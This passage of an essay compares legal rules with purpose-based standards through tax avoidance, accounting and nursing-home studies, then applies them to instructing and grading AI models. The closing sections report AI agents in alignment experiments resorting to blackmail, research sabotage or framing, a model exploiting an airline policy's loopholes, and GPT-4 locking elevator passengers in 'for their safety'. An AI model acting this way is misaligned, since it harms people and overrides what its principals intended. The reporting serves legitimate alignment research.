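| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, fixed before the shift | At most ten points of damage | A separate allowance for each room, hour and type of object |
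| Standard, settled after the shift | A judge looks only at the robot's speed and decides whether it was too fast | A judge weighs everything about the shift and decides whether the robot took reasonable care |

People who complain that rules fit badly are often comparing a simple rule with a complex standard. In *Rule-based Decision-making in the Development of Legal Institutions in Political Environments*, Schauer (2005) names the two ways a rule can fit badly. A speed limit is *over-inclusive* when it prohibits a skilled driver from safely exceeding it on an empty road, and *under-inclusive* when it allows someone to drive just below it in thick fog.

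Schauer considers over-inclusion by far the more common problem than under-inclusion. That is plausible for ordinary drivers, few of whom look for dangerous things to do within the speed limit. An optimizer does look for such specification gaps. More detailed rules can reduce both over-inclusion and under-inclusion, but every new distinction adds a threshold. Japan's fuel-economy targets, for example, had many weight steps, and car makers clustered their vehicles' weights at those steps.

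### An optimizer that does not know the limit

Suppose a factory gains 1 for each unit of smoke it emits and has the capacity to emit 130 units. A rule imposes a fixed fine of 50 if it emits more than 100 units. The factory gains 100 by stopping at the limit and 130 − 50 = 80 by emitting at full capacity, so it emits exactly 100.

Now replace the number with the words "a reasonable amount of smoke". A court will decide later how much is reasonable, and the factory expects that figure to follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation σ. Let F(x) be the probability that the court's limit turns out to be below x, which is also the factory's chance of a fine if it emits x. Its expected gain is

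$$x - 50\,F(x)$$

One more unit of smoke brings in 1 and raises the expected fine by 50 f(x), where f is the probability density of the court's limit. At the best level below 130, the two are equal:

$$1 = 50\,f(x)$$

The density there must be 0.02. For a normal distribution this happens at two points, one on each side of 100. The upper one is the worst choice in its neighborhood, because the density is falling there and further smoke adds less to the expected fine than to income. The lower one is

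$$x = 100 - \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{50}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}}$$

and the factory compares it with going all the way to 130.

| Standard deviation σ | Smoke emitted | Chance of a fine | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a known limit) | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| 5 | 91.7 | 4.8% | 89.3 |
| 10 | 88.2 | 12.0% | 82.3 |
| 20 | 130 | 93.3% | 83.3 |

A little uncertainty leads the factory to keep a margin voluntarily. With σ = 5 the margin is 8.3 units, almost exactly what the robot's owner had to impose to hold violations to 5 percent with errors of the same size. With σ = 10 the factory keeps a larger margin, but this is only slightly more profitable than emitting 130, which would bring it 80.1. Once σ passes about 11.8, ignoring the law is more profitable. With σ = 20 the density never reaches 0.02, so each extra unit always brings in more than it adds to the expected fine.

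The mathematics comes from Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a formal companion to their article *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984). They identify two opposing effects of uncertainty. It gives an offender some chance of escaping punishment, which encourages harm, but reducing the harm improves that chance, which encourages caution. Either effect can be stronger, even when courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Calfee and Craswell also assume that each further unit of harm brings the offender less than the last. Under that assumption, the factory could settle somewhere between 100 and 130. In this example the gain per unit is constant, so the factory jumps from about 88 straight to 130.

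This makes the fine hard to set. With σ = 20, a fine of 63 still leaves the factory at 130, while a fine of 64 brings it down to 86 and a fine of 100 to 76.5. Risk aversion makes people even more cautious, but a program trained to maximize its average reward has no such aversion.

Calfee and Craswell show that the caution depends on the size of the fine for a slight breach. If the payment instead starts at zero and grows with the excess over the court's limit, the incentive to stay too far below the line disappears. The incentive to do too much harm remains, but a lawmaker can correct it by dividing the payment by the chance of punishment at the desired level. If a unit of smoke near 100 does 1 of harm, the court charges the factory 2 for each unit above whatever limit it chooses. The factory then emits exactly 100, however uncertain the limit is. The court must name its limit and measure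 the excess, which is easier for smoke than for a scheme that either avoids a tax or doesn't.

Baker and Raskolnikov point out in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that mild uncertainty can reduce a firm's expected gain considerably while changing its behavior only slightly. When σ rises from 5 to 10, the factory cuts its smoke by 3.4 units and its expected gain falls by 7. They see this as a reason why large, well-advised companies lobby for clear rules, including ones less favorable to them. The factory would prefer a known limit of 90 to a vague one centered on 100 with σ = 5, because it would gain 90 instead of 89.3. The public would also get slightly less smoke.

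### Transactions nobody foresaw

A stricter rule can therefore be better for both sides when the law measures the right thing. The case for standards is stronger when the written measure leaves something out.

The tax scholar David Weisbach made this case in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). On Kaplow's reasoning, a lawmaker can accept a rule that treats rare conduct badly, because a mistake that seldom matters does little harm. Weisbach objected that rare transactions do not stay rare in tax law, because if a rule treats one too generously, advisers rearrange ordinary transactions to resemble it. In 1990, a British official could sensibly have left platinum sponge out of the rules on bonuses. By 1994, after the rules had been extended to other assets, NMB was paying its directors in platinum sponge.

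A lawmaker who relies on rules must cover unusual transactions as well as common ones, so the rules grow more complex. A standard that disregards transactions with no business purpose can apply to a scheme that nobody had thought of when Parliament passed the standard. Despite its name, an anti-avoidance rule is usually a standard of this kind, added to more specific rules.

Standards make searching for gaps less profitable, though it may still be worthwhile. Suppose a company could avoid £1 million of tax with a scheme costing £100,000 in fees. If the rules contain a gap and the court applies them literally, the company gains £900,000. If a standard lets courts strike down four such schemes in five, the expected gain falls to £100,000, but the scheme is still worth buying. If failed schemes also incur a penalty equal to the tax, the company expects to lose £700,000 and would need a 55 percent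 chance of success to break even. Much of the deterrence comes from the penalty, which is harder to justify when the company could not have known how a court would rule.

### What a fixed rule protects

People can learn what a rule requires before they act. A rule also treats people alike, at least in the respects it measures, and outsiders can check whether somebody complied. For example, under the South African constitution, police may hold a suspect for at most 48 hours before a court hearing. A court can check whether the police met this limit without deciding whether they behaved reasonably.

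Schauer gave his lecture to the prosecutor's office of the International Criminal Court, a new institution that some governments distrusted. He argued that such an institution benefits from rules because they let outsiders see what it is doing. He also warned that decision-makers overrate their own judgment. For example, research on whether offenders will be dangerous has found that predictions based on recorded characteristics tend to be more accurate than those based on clinicians' interviews. But he presented the choice between rules and discretion as a choice between two kinds of error, since rigid rules prevent good judges from reaching the right answer and discretion lets poor judges reach the wrong one.

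Rules also have an advantage when the optimizer can influence what the standard will require. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, consider a regulator who wants banks to hold more capital but does not know what this would cost them. Under a standard, the regulator can infer banks' costs from their behavior before settling the requirement. A large bank can therefore add less capital than it otherwise would, so that the regulator overestimates its costs and sets a lower requirement.

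Suppose there is only one bank, and extra capital is worth 10 to the public. Raising it costs the bank 6 if its costs are low and 14 if they are high, and the regulator puts the chance of low costs at 80 percent. A rule that requires the capital has an expected net benefit of

$$0.8 \times (10 - 6) + 0.2 \times (10 - 14) = 2.4$$

Suppose that, under a standard, a low-cost bank could raise the capital immediately for 6 or later for 11. If the bank waits, the regulator must decide whether to make it spend 11 for a benefit of 10. A regulator who weighs costs against benefits will not require it, and the bank, expecting this, does nothing. Kotowski and colleagues call this a "credibility crisis" for strict standards.

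The result changes when there are many small banks. None of them can shift the requirement by holding back, so the regulator can learn more about their true costs from their conduct. Standards then tend to do better than rules when the regulator starts out very unsure and late adjustments cost little. Copies of one trained policy hold back or comply together, so a developer who set a standard by watching them would be closer to the position of a regulator facing one large bank.

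Once a rule is in place, it is immune to this kind of posturing because the regulator has already committed itself. In practice, though, companies can posture before the rule exists, by exaggerating their costs when a regulator consults them. Kotowski and colleagues assume perfect enforcement of rules and deliberately leave out the avoidance Weisbach described, so their comparison doesn't cover creative compliance.

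### Predictable to whom

The argument from notice assumes that a clear rule lets people predict what will happen to them. In *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty*, Raban (2010) replies that this confuses how well lawyers can predict a court's decision with how well people can predict the consequences of what they do.

He illustrates the difference with a California case from 1968. A contractor had agreed to replace the metal cover of a steam turbine and to pay for any property damage connected with the work. A piece of metal fell and damaged the turbine. The contractor offered evidence that both sides had meant the clause to cover only third parties' property. Under the traditional rule, a court ignores such evidence when the words of the contract are clear. The California Supreme Court let the contractor present it, applying a looser test of whether the words could reasonably have the meaning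 the contractor claimed.

Critics said the decision reduced certainty. Raban answers that if the parties shared that understanding, the clear rule would have defeated what they both expected. Defenders of the traditional rule concede that this sometimes happens, but argue that the rule still makes outcomes more predictable overall.

Both sides may be right about different people. Someone who relies on custom and ordinary fairness may find "act in good faith" easier to predict than a hundred pages of definitions. A company with a tax department will probably find the hundred pages easier. That difference would suit a lawmaker worried about creative compliance, because the standard would be roughly predictable to honest people but not to those looking for gaps.

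Raban's argument depends on a shared sense of what is fair, so it is weakest where people disagree about fairness, as they do with tax avoidance. A standard of "acceptable tax planning" would leave taxpayers on both sides of that disagreement unsure what the law allows.

### How each form turns into the other

Rules and standards differ less in practice than in theory. Courts that apply a standard repeatedly develop tests, presumptions and exceptions. Schauer (2005) examines this process, known as *rulification*, in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards*. Conversely, rules become more like standards when courts interpret them in light of their purpose or add exceptions for hard cases, as the UK Supreme Court did when it required the conditions on UBS's shares to have a business purpose. In *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003), Schauer argued that the two forms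 therefore grow more alike.

Coenen's *Rules Against Rulification* (2014) describes a case in which a higher court reversed the process. U.S. police may search a car if there is a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime. In *Florida v. Harris*, Florida's supreme court had held that a drug dog's alert was not enough unless the state produced the dog's training and certification records, its field record, and evidence of its handler's experience. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this as a "strict evidentiary checklist" and told the lower courts to consider all the circumstances, so that strong evidence on one point could make up for weak evidence on another.

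An optimizer can learn from a checklist of that kind what to produce. A police force that wanted more searches could make sure its dogs had the right papers, whether or not they were good at finding drugs. Even without a checklist, repeated decisions make a standard easier to predict. If rulings reduce the factory's uncertainty from σ = 10 to σ = 5 and then to zero, its smoke rises from 88.2 units to 91.7 and then to 100. The deterrent effect of a new standard may therefore fade as case law accumulates.

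Higher courts can forbid lower courts to make subsidiary rules, but Coenen notes that such a ban can freeze the development of the law and limits what higher courts can learn from lower courts' experiments. It can also make decisions look uniform when they are not, because the courts all recite the same broad test but apply it differently.

### Searching the adjudicator

A standard gives an optimizer no fixed text to exploit, so the optimizer studies the adjudicator instead. *Corporate Shams*, an empirical study of court rulings on corporate tax abuse, explains how lawyers for both the government and companies can exploit its findings. Instead of looking for gaps in a rule's wording, a company can learn which facts tend to persuade judges and arrange to have those facts.

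The result of this search depends on the adjudicator's mistakes. Suppose a tax office approves 5 percent of abusive schemes by accident, and its mistakes are independent. A company that can submit ten schemes for advance approval has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one through, just as one of ten slightly unsafe robots was likely to pass its owner's test. Charging for each attempt, or penalizing failed ones, makes repeated attempts less attractive. A systematic mistake is worse because a company needs to discover it only once. If the office approves any scheme that comes with a thick file of business reasons, the company can attach one to every later scheme.

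The adjudicator also needs evidence that the optimizer doesn't control. If the robot's owner replaces the ten-point limit with "take reasonable care" but judges the robot by the same sensor records, trips through the storeroom will still look careful. The new standard can catch careless trips there only if somebody inspects the storeroom in person.

Some adjudicators have the evidence but decline to use their power. Nielsen (2021), in *Textualism Without Tax Shelters*, reports that judges who prioritize a statute's words have increasingly rejected or limited anti-abuse doctrines because they think such doctrines undermine taxpayers' reliance on the law. A company before such a judge can go back to searching the text for loopholes. The regulator in the bank example is also unwilling to act, but because of the cost. If it publicly committed to enforcing the standard even when a late correction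 is expensive, the bank would lose its reason to hold back.

Adjudicators must also agree with one another reasonably well, because too much uncertainty may lead the factory to emit everything it can. In *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law*, Choi (2019) attributes some disagreement to the design of the American anti-abuse tests. Courts have traditionally framed these tests as lists of factors about the taxpayer's conduct, with no reference to the statute at issue. Some judges consider the statute anyway, which makes the results inconsistent. Choi proposes treating the tests as presumptions about how to read a statute, which would tie them to the text.

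Greater agreement helps only if the adjudicators agree about the harm. If they all respond to the same surface features, such as the thick file, their verdicts become easy to predict and exploit. Whether a judge, an agency or a language model applies it, a standard restrains an optimizer better than a rule only if doing less harm is the easiest way to win approval.

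## What happened when regulators replaced rules with principles

Around 1990, British accounting regulators added broad principles, or standards in Kaplow's sense, to their precise rules to try to stop companies from hiding debt. McBarnet, whose account runs to 2001, compares this reform with similar attempts in British and Australian tax law.

### British company accounts

In 1989, Parliament responded to orphan subsidiaries by adding a broader test of control. A company had to include another in its group accounts if it had a "participating interest" in that company and actually exercised control over it. Legislators chose not to define these terms further, so that advisers would have less detail to exploit.

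Advisers still looked for ways around the wording. In a *deadlocked joint venture*, two owners each hold half and neither can outvote the other. Suppose the company with the £60 million debt limit sets one up with a partner, and the venture borrows £30 million. Each owner claims that it doesn't actually exercise control, so the £30 million appears in neither group's accounts. The claim may even be true. But the definition depended on control, while a lender wants to know who will have to repay the debt, so even a broad principle can have a specification gap.

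FRS 5, which required companies to report the substance of transactions, took nine years and four drafts. Critics called its approach vague, uncertain and impractical, and their demands for guidance led to the detailed examples.

The broadest power was the legal requirement that accounts give "a true and fair view". If following a specific rule would not give such a view, directors had to depart from it. The Financial Reporting Review Panel, which began enforcing the new regime in 1991, announced that technical compliance would not protect accounts it firmly believed were not true and fair. The courts could back the Panel by making directors pay personally for revising their accounts.

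By 2001 the panel had never used the override against creative compliance. It had enforced FRS 5's substance requirement once, against a small company, and had taken nobody to court. It paid more attention to companies that had invoked the override to depart from a rule. It tended to make them follow the rule, even when there was strong opinion that the resulting accounts were not true and fair.

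Some companies argued that they could meet the requirement by giving the true picture in the notes and leaving the figures as the rules produced them. A company could then report £60 million of debt, describe another £20 million in a note, and stay within its bank's debt limit, which applies to the reported figures.

McBarnet attributes the panel's caution to the risks of going to court. "A daft judge can kill a standard", one regulator told her and Whelan. Even a victory could backfire, as the conviction of Argyll's directors had. The panel's chairman called its powers "draconian". There was also doubt about using a general principle to counter something Parliament had written into the law.

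An unused power can still deter. David Tweedie, who chaired the board that wrote FRS 5, compared the regime to a cross-eyed javelin thrower, who may not win but keeps the crowd on the edge of its seats. Similarly, the factory that was slightly unsure of its smoke limit kept a margin below it. But it did so because of the fine, and companies that never see a penalty may stop expecting one. McBarnet doubted that the panel had so few cases because companies had reformed, since practices that others in business called "bullish" continued. Her interviews can't establish whether such practices became rarer, which would require counting hidden debts before and after the reform.

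### Ramsay and general anti-avoidance rules

British judges introduced a similar principle into tax law. In the *Ramsay* case of 1981, a company had bought a ready-made scheme for creating a tax loss. It made two loans at 11 percent interest, then raised the rate on one to 22 percent and cut the rate on the other to zero. The higher rate made the first loan more valuable, and the company sold it at a gain that it claimed was tax-free. Other steps produced a matching loss, which the company wanted to set against a real gain. The judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, remarked that the deals had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch". They looked at the steps together and found no real loss.

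Advisers used these remarks to design the next schemes. They added a business purpose and recorded it with what one interviewee called "careful minuting". They also stretched the schemes over a longer period and built in gaps and contingencies, so that the outcome no longer looked certain from the start. These changes gave judges the facts that had been missing in *Ramsay*, without making the schemes any less costly to the public.

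The tax authority also limited its own use of the new approach. It negotiated with professional bodies over where the approach would apply. Its inspectors needed central clearance before they could invoke *Ramsay*, because losing a badly chosen case might have weakened the doctrine in all other cases.

Even so, the courts continued to apply the principle. The UK Supreme Court ruled against UBS's bonus scheme even though its forfeiture risk was a contingency of this kind, but the ruling came twelve years later.

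Australia put its principle into legislation as a general anti-avoidance rule. In 1999 a government-commissioned review, the Ralph Report, recommended stating that the rule would not apply to ordinary uses of the tax law's structure, and having a board review how officials applied it. The aim was to give taxpayers clarity without "mapping the minefield" for avoiders. McBarnet replied that this only restates the problem, because guidance clear enough to reassure honest taxpayers also helps avoiders get around the rule. When the Australian tax office moved against artificial investment schemes, critics accused it of changing the law retrospectively.

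Britain passed its own, narrower general anti-abuse rule in 2013. It covers only arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. Before using it, the tax authority must consult an independent panel, the same one that objected to rewarding staff in bullion. The high threshold answers much of the complaint about uncertainty, but it leaves less extreme schemes to *Ramsay* and to specific rules. The rule's effect on avoidance is hard to isolate because Parliament also toughened penalties and payment rules for users of tax schemes in the following years.

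### Thirty-one standards or a thousand regulations

Nursing-home inspection allows a more direct comparison of rules and standards. In 1987, after a series of scandals, Australia adopted 31 broad standards for nursing homes, such as respect for residents' dignity and a "homelike environment". The United States had repeatedly split its federal standards into narrower ones, and by 1986 it had more than 500. With state regulations added, most American inspectors were checking over a thousand.

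Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, expected the Australian standards to be too vague for inspectors to apply consistently. To test this, the researchers sent an experienced nurse into 50 homes in two states at the same time as the official team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team did not discuss the standards during the visit. Each rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action. They agreed on the "homelike environment" standard in 88 percent of homes, and in 94 percent after comparing notes. The article sets these results beside three American studies:

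| Study | Homes | Who made the two inspections | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 50 | Official team and one nurse, same visit | Correlation of 0.93 between total scores, 0.96 after conferring |
| Wisconsin | 20 | State team and federal team, about a month apart | Both cited 8% of the deficiencies found |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | State team and independent team, same visit | Both cited 58% of the deficiencies found |
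| Tennessee | 21 | Two state teams, a day apart | The second cited 25% of the regulations cited by the first |

These measures are not equivalent. Suppose there are 500 regulations, one team cites 20, another cites 40, and they have 5 citations in common. The second team has repeated only a quarter of the first team's citations, as in Tennessee. But the teams agree on 450 of the 500 regulations, or 90 percent, because both pass most of them. A high pass rate doesn't explain the agreement in Australia, where the homes in the study met only 18 of the 31 standards on average, and the nurse and the team agreed about failures as often as about passes. The Australian result is therefore solid, though the gap between the countries is smaller than the table suggests.

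Braithwaite and Braithwaite explain this by the *reliability paradox*, in which making each part of the law more precise can make the whole less consistent. They watched 103 inspections in the two countries. No American team could keep a thousand regulations in mind, so inspectors formed a general impression of what was wrong and then looked for a regulation to cite. One inspector said they used a tenth of the regulations repeatedly and never used most of them. The same problem could produce three citations or none, depending on how hard a team searched. Adding regulations gave inspectors more discretion, the opposite of what lawmakers intended. Australian teams could discuss the evidence for all 31 standards one by one, and they had to explain their ratings to the home's managers.

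Precise measures also invited creative compliance. Where inspectors counted how many nursing home residents took part in activities, managers had sleeping residents wheeled in. "Give us the rules and we'll play the game", one administrator said. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) describes an American home that had to write goals into its residents' care plans and chose ones it could easily meet. One was that a resident would not put food in her purse on three days out of seven.

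However, two inspectors can agree because they both miss the same thing. American inspectors watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10 percent or more, while the Australian visits consistently failed to reveal such errors. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede this. They also concede that their samples were small and note the probable disagreement between inspectors from different Australian states. The broad standards also had unusual support, because government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated them together and 93 percent of directors of nursing had taken a course on them.

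John Braithwaite developed the argument into a general theory in *Rules and Principles* (2002). He proposed that rules give more certainty than principles when the conduct is simple, stable and of little economic importance, as with most speed limits, but less when it is complex, changing and lucrative. He expected the greatest certainty from binding principles illustrated by non-binding rules and applied by people who regularly discuss what the principles mean. The nursing-home study supports his claim about complexity but is weaker evidence about lucrative conduct, because nursing homes did not have specialist advisers finding ways to improve their ratings, as banks do for tax.

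### Experiments with leases

Accounting researchers have used leases to test how companies make reporting decisions. A company that leases a machine for most of the machine's useful life is in much the same position as one that borrowed money to buy it. Under the old American rule, such a lease counted as debt if it ran for at least 75 percent of the machine's life, so a seven-year lease on a machine that lasts ten years could stay off the balance sheet. The old international standard counted a lease as debt if it covered "the major part" of the machine's life.

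Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two experiments with chief financial officers. Under the less precise standard, the officers agreed with one another more and were less likely to report aggressively by keeping a lease out of the company's debts. A strong audit committee restrained them only under the precise standard. Lim and Cheng (2016), in *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation*, report that nearly 100 executives took part and attribute the result to fear of second-guessing, regulation and lawsuits. They also cite an experiment in which 97 auditors were more willing to restrain aggressive clients under principles-based standards.

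The effect may depend on how a company pays its executives. Hunter, Rose and colleagues, in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, gave a similar case to 135 senior accountants and finance officers from the United States and Bangladesh. Their imaginary company was just short of its profit forecast and could reach it by keeping a lease off the balance sheet. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 meant definitely reporting the lease as debt. The average answers were:

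| How the company pays its executives | Precise rule | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Shares they can sell at any time | 5.60 | 6.93 |
| Shares they must hold for at least five years | 6.39 | 5.09 |

The principle led to more cautious reporting when executives could sell at once, as in the earlier experiments, and to less cautious reporting when they had to wait. This reversal is statistically significant, but neither difference between rule and principle is significant by itself, with only about 34 people per group. Hunter and colleagues suggest that people freed from short-term targets worry less about oversight and use the flexibility of a vague standard to hide long-term debts. They found no sign in their follow-up questions that fear of regulators explained the reporting decisions, but concern for the lease's economic substance partly did.

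The same paper describes an experiment by Peytcheva that showed people a picture that can look like either a duck or a rabbit and paid them more for calling it a rabbit. When the picture was fairly clear, people gave similar answers under rules and under principles. When it was ambiguous, fewer people gave the higher-paying answer under principles than under rules. This suggests that principles can make people more careful in ambiguous cases, where vague wording seems to leave them the most freedom.

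Real company accounts provide similar evidence on leases. *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards* (Collins, Pasewark and Riley, 2012) matched large companies that used American accounting with ones that used international standards, and compared their leases from 2007 to 2009. According to Lim and Cheng's summary, the companies under the American rule were more likely to keep leases off the balance sheet.

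Beyond leases, Lim and Cheng found contradictory results. In one study, American companies that relied more on the principles-based parts of US accounting standards reported earnings that better predicted future cash flows. Another study compared companies in 20 countries that adopted international standards in 2005 with companies elsewhere. Earnings quality fell among the adopters, which smoothed their profits more and reported losses more slowly.

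Cunningham (2007), in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law*, raises an objection that may help to reconcile these results. He argues that single provisions can be more like rules or more like principles, but that whole legal and accounting systems can't, because each contains both kinds and they change one another in use. For example, repeated court decisions have made the broad duties of company directors more rule-like. A country that adopts international standards therefore imports a mixture of rules and principles, which its own regulators and courts then apply. The lease studies are easier to interpret because they isolate one provision. Cunningham suspects that the label "principles-based" survives mainly because jurisdictions use it to make their own systems look better than their rivals'.

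### People who judged their own breaches

McBarnet concluded that changing the law would not be enough to end creative compliance, and that taxpayers and their advisers also had to learn to respect the law's spirit. Britain's first Covid-19 lockdown shows how that attitude can go wrong. For *Creative Non-compliance*, Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson (2021) interviewed 47 people in mid-2020, and 38 of them said they had broken the restrictions. Most of the 38 did not reject the rules and said they had kept to their purpose, if not to the details. The paper calls this *creative non-compliance*, the reverse of what the companies McBarnet studied did.

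An 18-year-old woman had gone for a walk with her father, who lived alone, before the rules allowed it. She thought this only bent the rule because they stayed outdoors and two meters apart, whereas staying at his house would have broken it. A 61-year-old man compared his choices to driving at 80 or 90 miles an hour on an empty motorway. Some interviewees pointed out that the government had told people to use their common sense. Interviewees also condemned a senior government adviser who had driven more than 200 miles during the lockdown and defended the trip as lawful, because they thought he had used the details of the rules to evade their purpose.

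Some of these breaches probably did no harm, and a strict rule against walking outdoors with one's father may well have been too broad. But people were judging their own cases, and others carried part of the risk. A visit with a one in a thousand chance of passing on the virus looks safe to the two households involved, yet a million such visits would infect about a thousand people. A fixed limit on visits controls that total only crudely, but it does not depend on each visitor's estimate of the risk.

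The researchers recruited interviewees through Facebook advertisements and selected them for variety, so the 38 out of 47 can't be generalized to the whole country. People also explained their conduct afterwards, when an appeal to the law's spirit made it sound better. The study shows that people who accept a rule's purpose can use that purpose as an excuse, but not how often it guided their conduct.

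### What it takes to enforce a principle

Only the nursing-home and accounting studies compare what people did under rules with what they did under principles. McBarnet's interviews explain how companies and regulators gradually weakened principles, but without a comparison group they can't show whether precise rules would have done worse. Her account and the nursing-home study can both be right if enforcement explains the different outcomes. Australian inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours in each home, talked to the residents and returned to homes that worried them, while the British review panel was afraid to use a power it had.

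The financial officers in Agoglia and colleagues' study also seem to have been cautious because they feared later judgment, and that fear may fade if the judgment turns out to be lenient. In Lim and Cheng's experiment on a case of aggressive accounting, most mock juries found against the auditor when the accounts broke a precise standard, but most found in the auditor's favor for the same reporting choice when the standard was imprecise. However, shareholders' lawsuits over American accounts from 1996 to 2005 more often cited the principles-based areas, perhaps because companies accused of breaking a complicated rule can plead an innocent mistake.

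Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021) model this trade-off mathematically in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*. Principles allow reports to give investors more information because each project can have its own benchmark, but this also makes the principles harder to enforce. A regulator who replaces a numerical rule with a principle therefore needs more inspectors, better evidence and more willingness to risk losing in court.

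## Instructing and judging AI systems by purpose

AI developers can get inspectors far more cheaply than regulators can, because one model can inspect another. Some automated checks apply rules, such as a program that runs code against fixed tests or a filter that blocks a listed phrase. A *model grader* is a language model that applies a standard, by reading each answer and deciding whether it fits a written principle such as "be honest".

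*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares AI training with a legal system. Its main example is constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers write a list of principles, which corresponds to legislation. A model then criticizes and revises draft answers using a randomly chosen principle, and later judges which of two answers fits a principle better. These steps correspond to adjudication, and training on the results corresponds to enforcement.

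Cheap AI verdicts weaken Kaplow's cost argument for rules. In the earlier example, a list of hazardous substances paid for itself after 500 inquiries. If a model could settle each inquiry for ten pence instead of £1,000, the list would pay for itself only after five million. Developers already use verdicts on that scale. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had a model answer 14,274 prompts 16 times each and grade every answer against the eight sections of a written specification, producing about 1.8 million verdicts.

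A fast grader also lets a model submit a plan and get a verdict before it acts, so a standard can give almost as much notice as a rule. But an optimizer can keep submitting plans until one passes, and inexpensive verdicts can still be wrong.

### Forbidding an outcome instead of a method

Anthropic stopped Claude Opus 4.5 from using the airline workarounds by changing the policy's wording. The new version specified that the airline meant to prevent flight changes by any means, not only direct ones. The system card reports that the behavior disappeared but gives no figures.

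By Kaplow's test of timing, the new wording is mostly a better rule, because its content is fixed before the model acts. Anyone can check compliance by comparing the passenger's flights before and after. Like the British order that taxed heated water, the wording works because it applies to the result. Canceling and rebooking, upgrading first, and any method nobody has thought of yet all end in a changed flight.

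The statement of intent matters in unclear cases, where the wording works as a standard. Suppose a passenger cancels a trip for good and a week later asks for a ticket to the same city. To decide whether that is a change, the model has to consider what the airline was trying to prevent.

A ban on outcomes can also be over-inclusive. It stops a passenger who would pay the full price difference for a more flexible ticket, which the airline might have been glad to sell. It also requires the drafter to name the outcome, which is easy for an airline but not for a lawmaker who wants companies to treat their lenders fairly.

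### Rules with and without reasons

Two experiments from 2026 compare ways of telling a model what its developers want. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on answers it had written with a specification in its prompt. They repeated the training with different specifications. One explained the values behind each principle, another divided the principles into detailed sub-rules, and a third kept only the headings.

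The versions with explanations and with sub-rules did about equally well on tests of harmful conduct, and the bare headings helped less. So detail seems to help, but this experiment gives no reason to prefer explanations to detailed rules. A fourth version, which dropped the principles about helpfulness, reduced misconduct most, but the model's score on harmless tasks in one benchmark fell from 76.6 to 66.8.

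In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit from including reasons in training. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing somebody for a crime. The model misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

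The researchers gave the model extra instructions to get those explanations, and these may have improved its answers in other ways too. But the same conclusion is supported by a separate dataset containing only conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on it worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times larger made up of near-copies of the test, and the resulting model also behaved better in a broader assessment.

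Training on near-copies of a test resembles patching. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Neither experiment gave the model a rule with a loophole. A model that learns to avoid blackmail, which is plainly wrong, may still use a gap in an airline's policy to help a sympathetic customer.

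### When interpreters disagree

A stated purpose helps only if the model interprets it as the writer intended. Researchers asked GPT-4 to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A previous passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and a lockdown. When a couple asked for the lobby, the model locked them in for their own safety. It later released them on the grounds that holding them longer might do more harm than good.

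To measure such disagreement, He and colleagues turned 56 principles from an earlier Claude constitution into rules and asked five open-weight models whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in over 85 percent of them.

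They measure disagreement by entropy:

$$D = -\sum_{y} p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

where p(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y. With two possible verdicts, D is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. If one interpreter in twelve dissents, D is 0.41.

They then tried two remedies on 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. One was to prescribe a method of interpretation. For the five rules that had divided the models most, the researchers told all five models to read the rule narrowly, read it broadly, or follow one of ten traditional canons that judges use. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models were given no method. Almost any method reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit.

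The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. A small model proposed new wordings, and a larger one judged the conversations under each wording, using all twelve methods in turn. The best revisions of another five rules produced these results:

| Subject of the rule | Change in wording | D before | D after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | From opposing them to not promoting or condoning them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
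| Privacy, family and property | From respecting them to not infringing them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | From respecting the right to containing nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | From minimizing them to prioritizing actions that reduce them | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | The same change | 0.337 | 0.016 |

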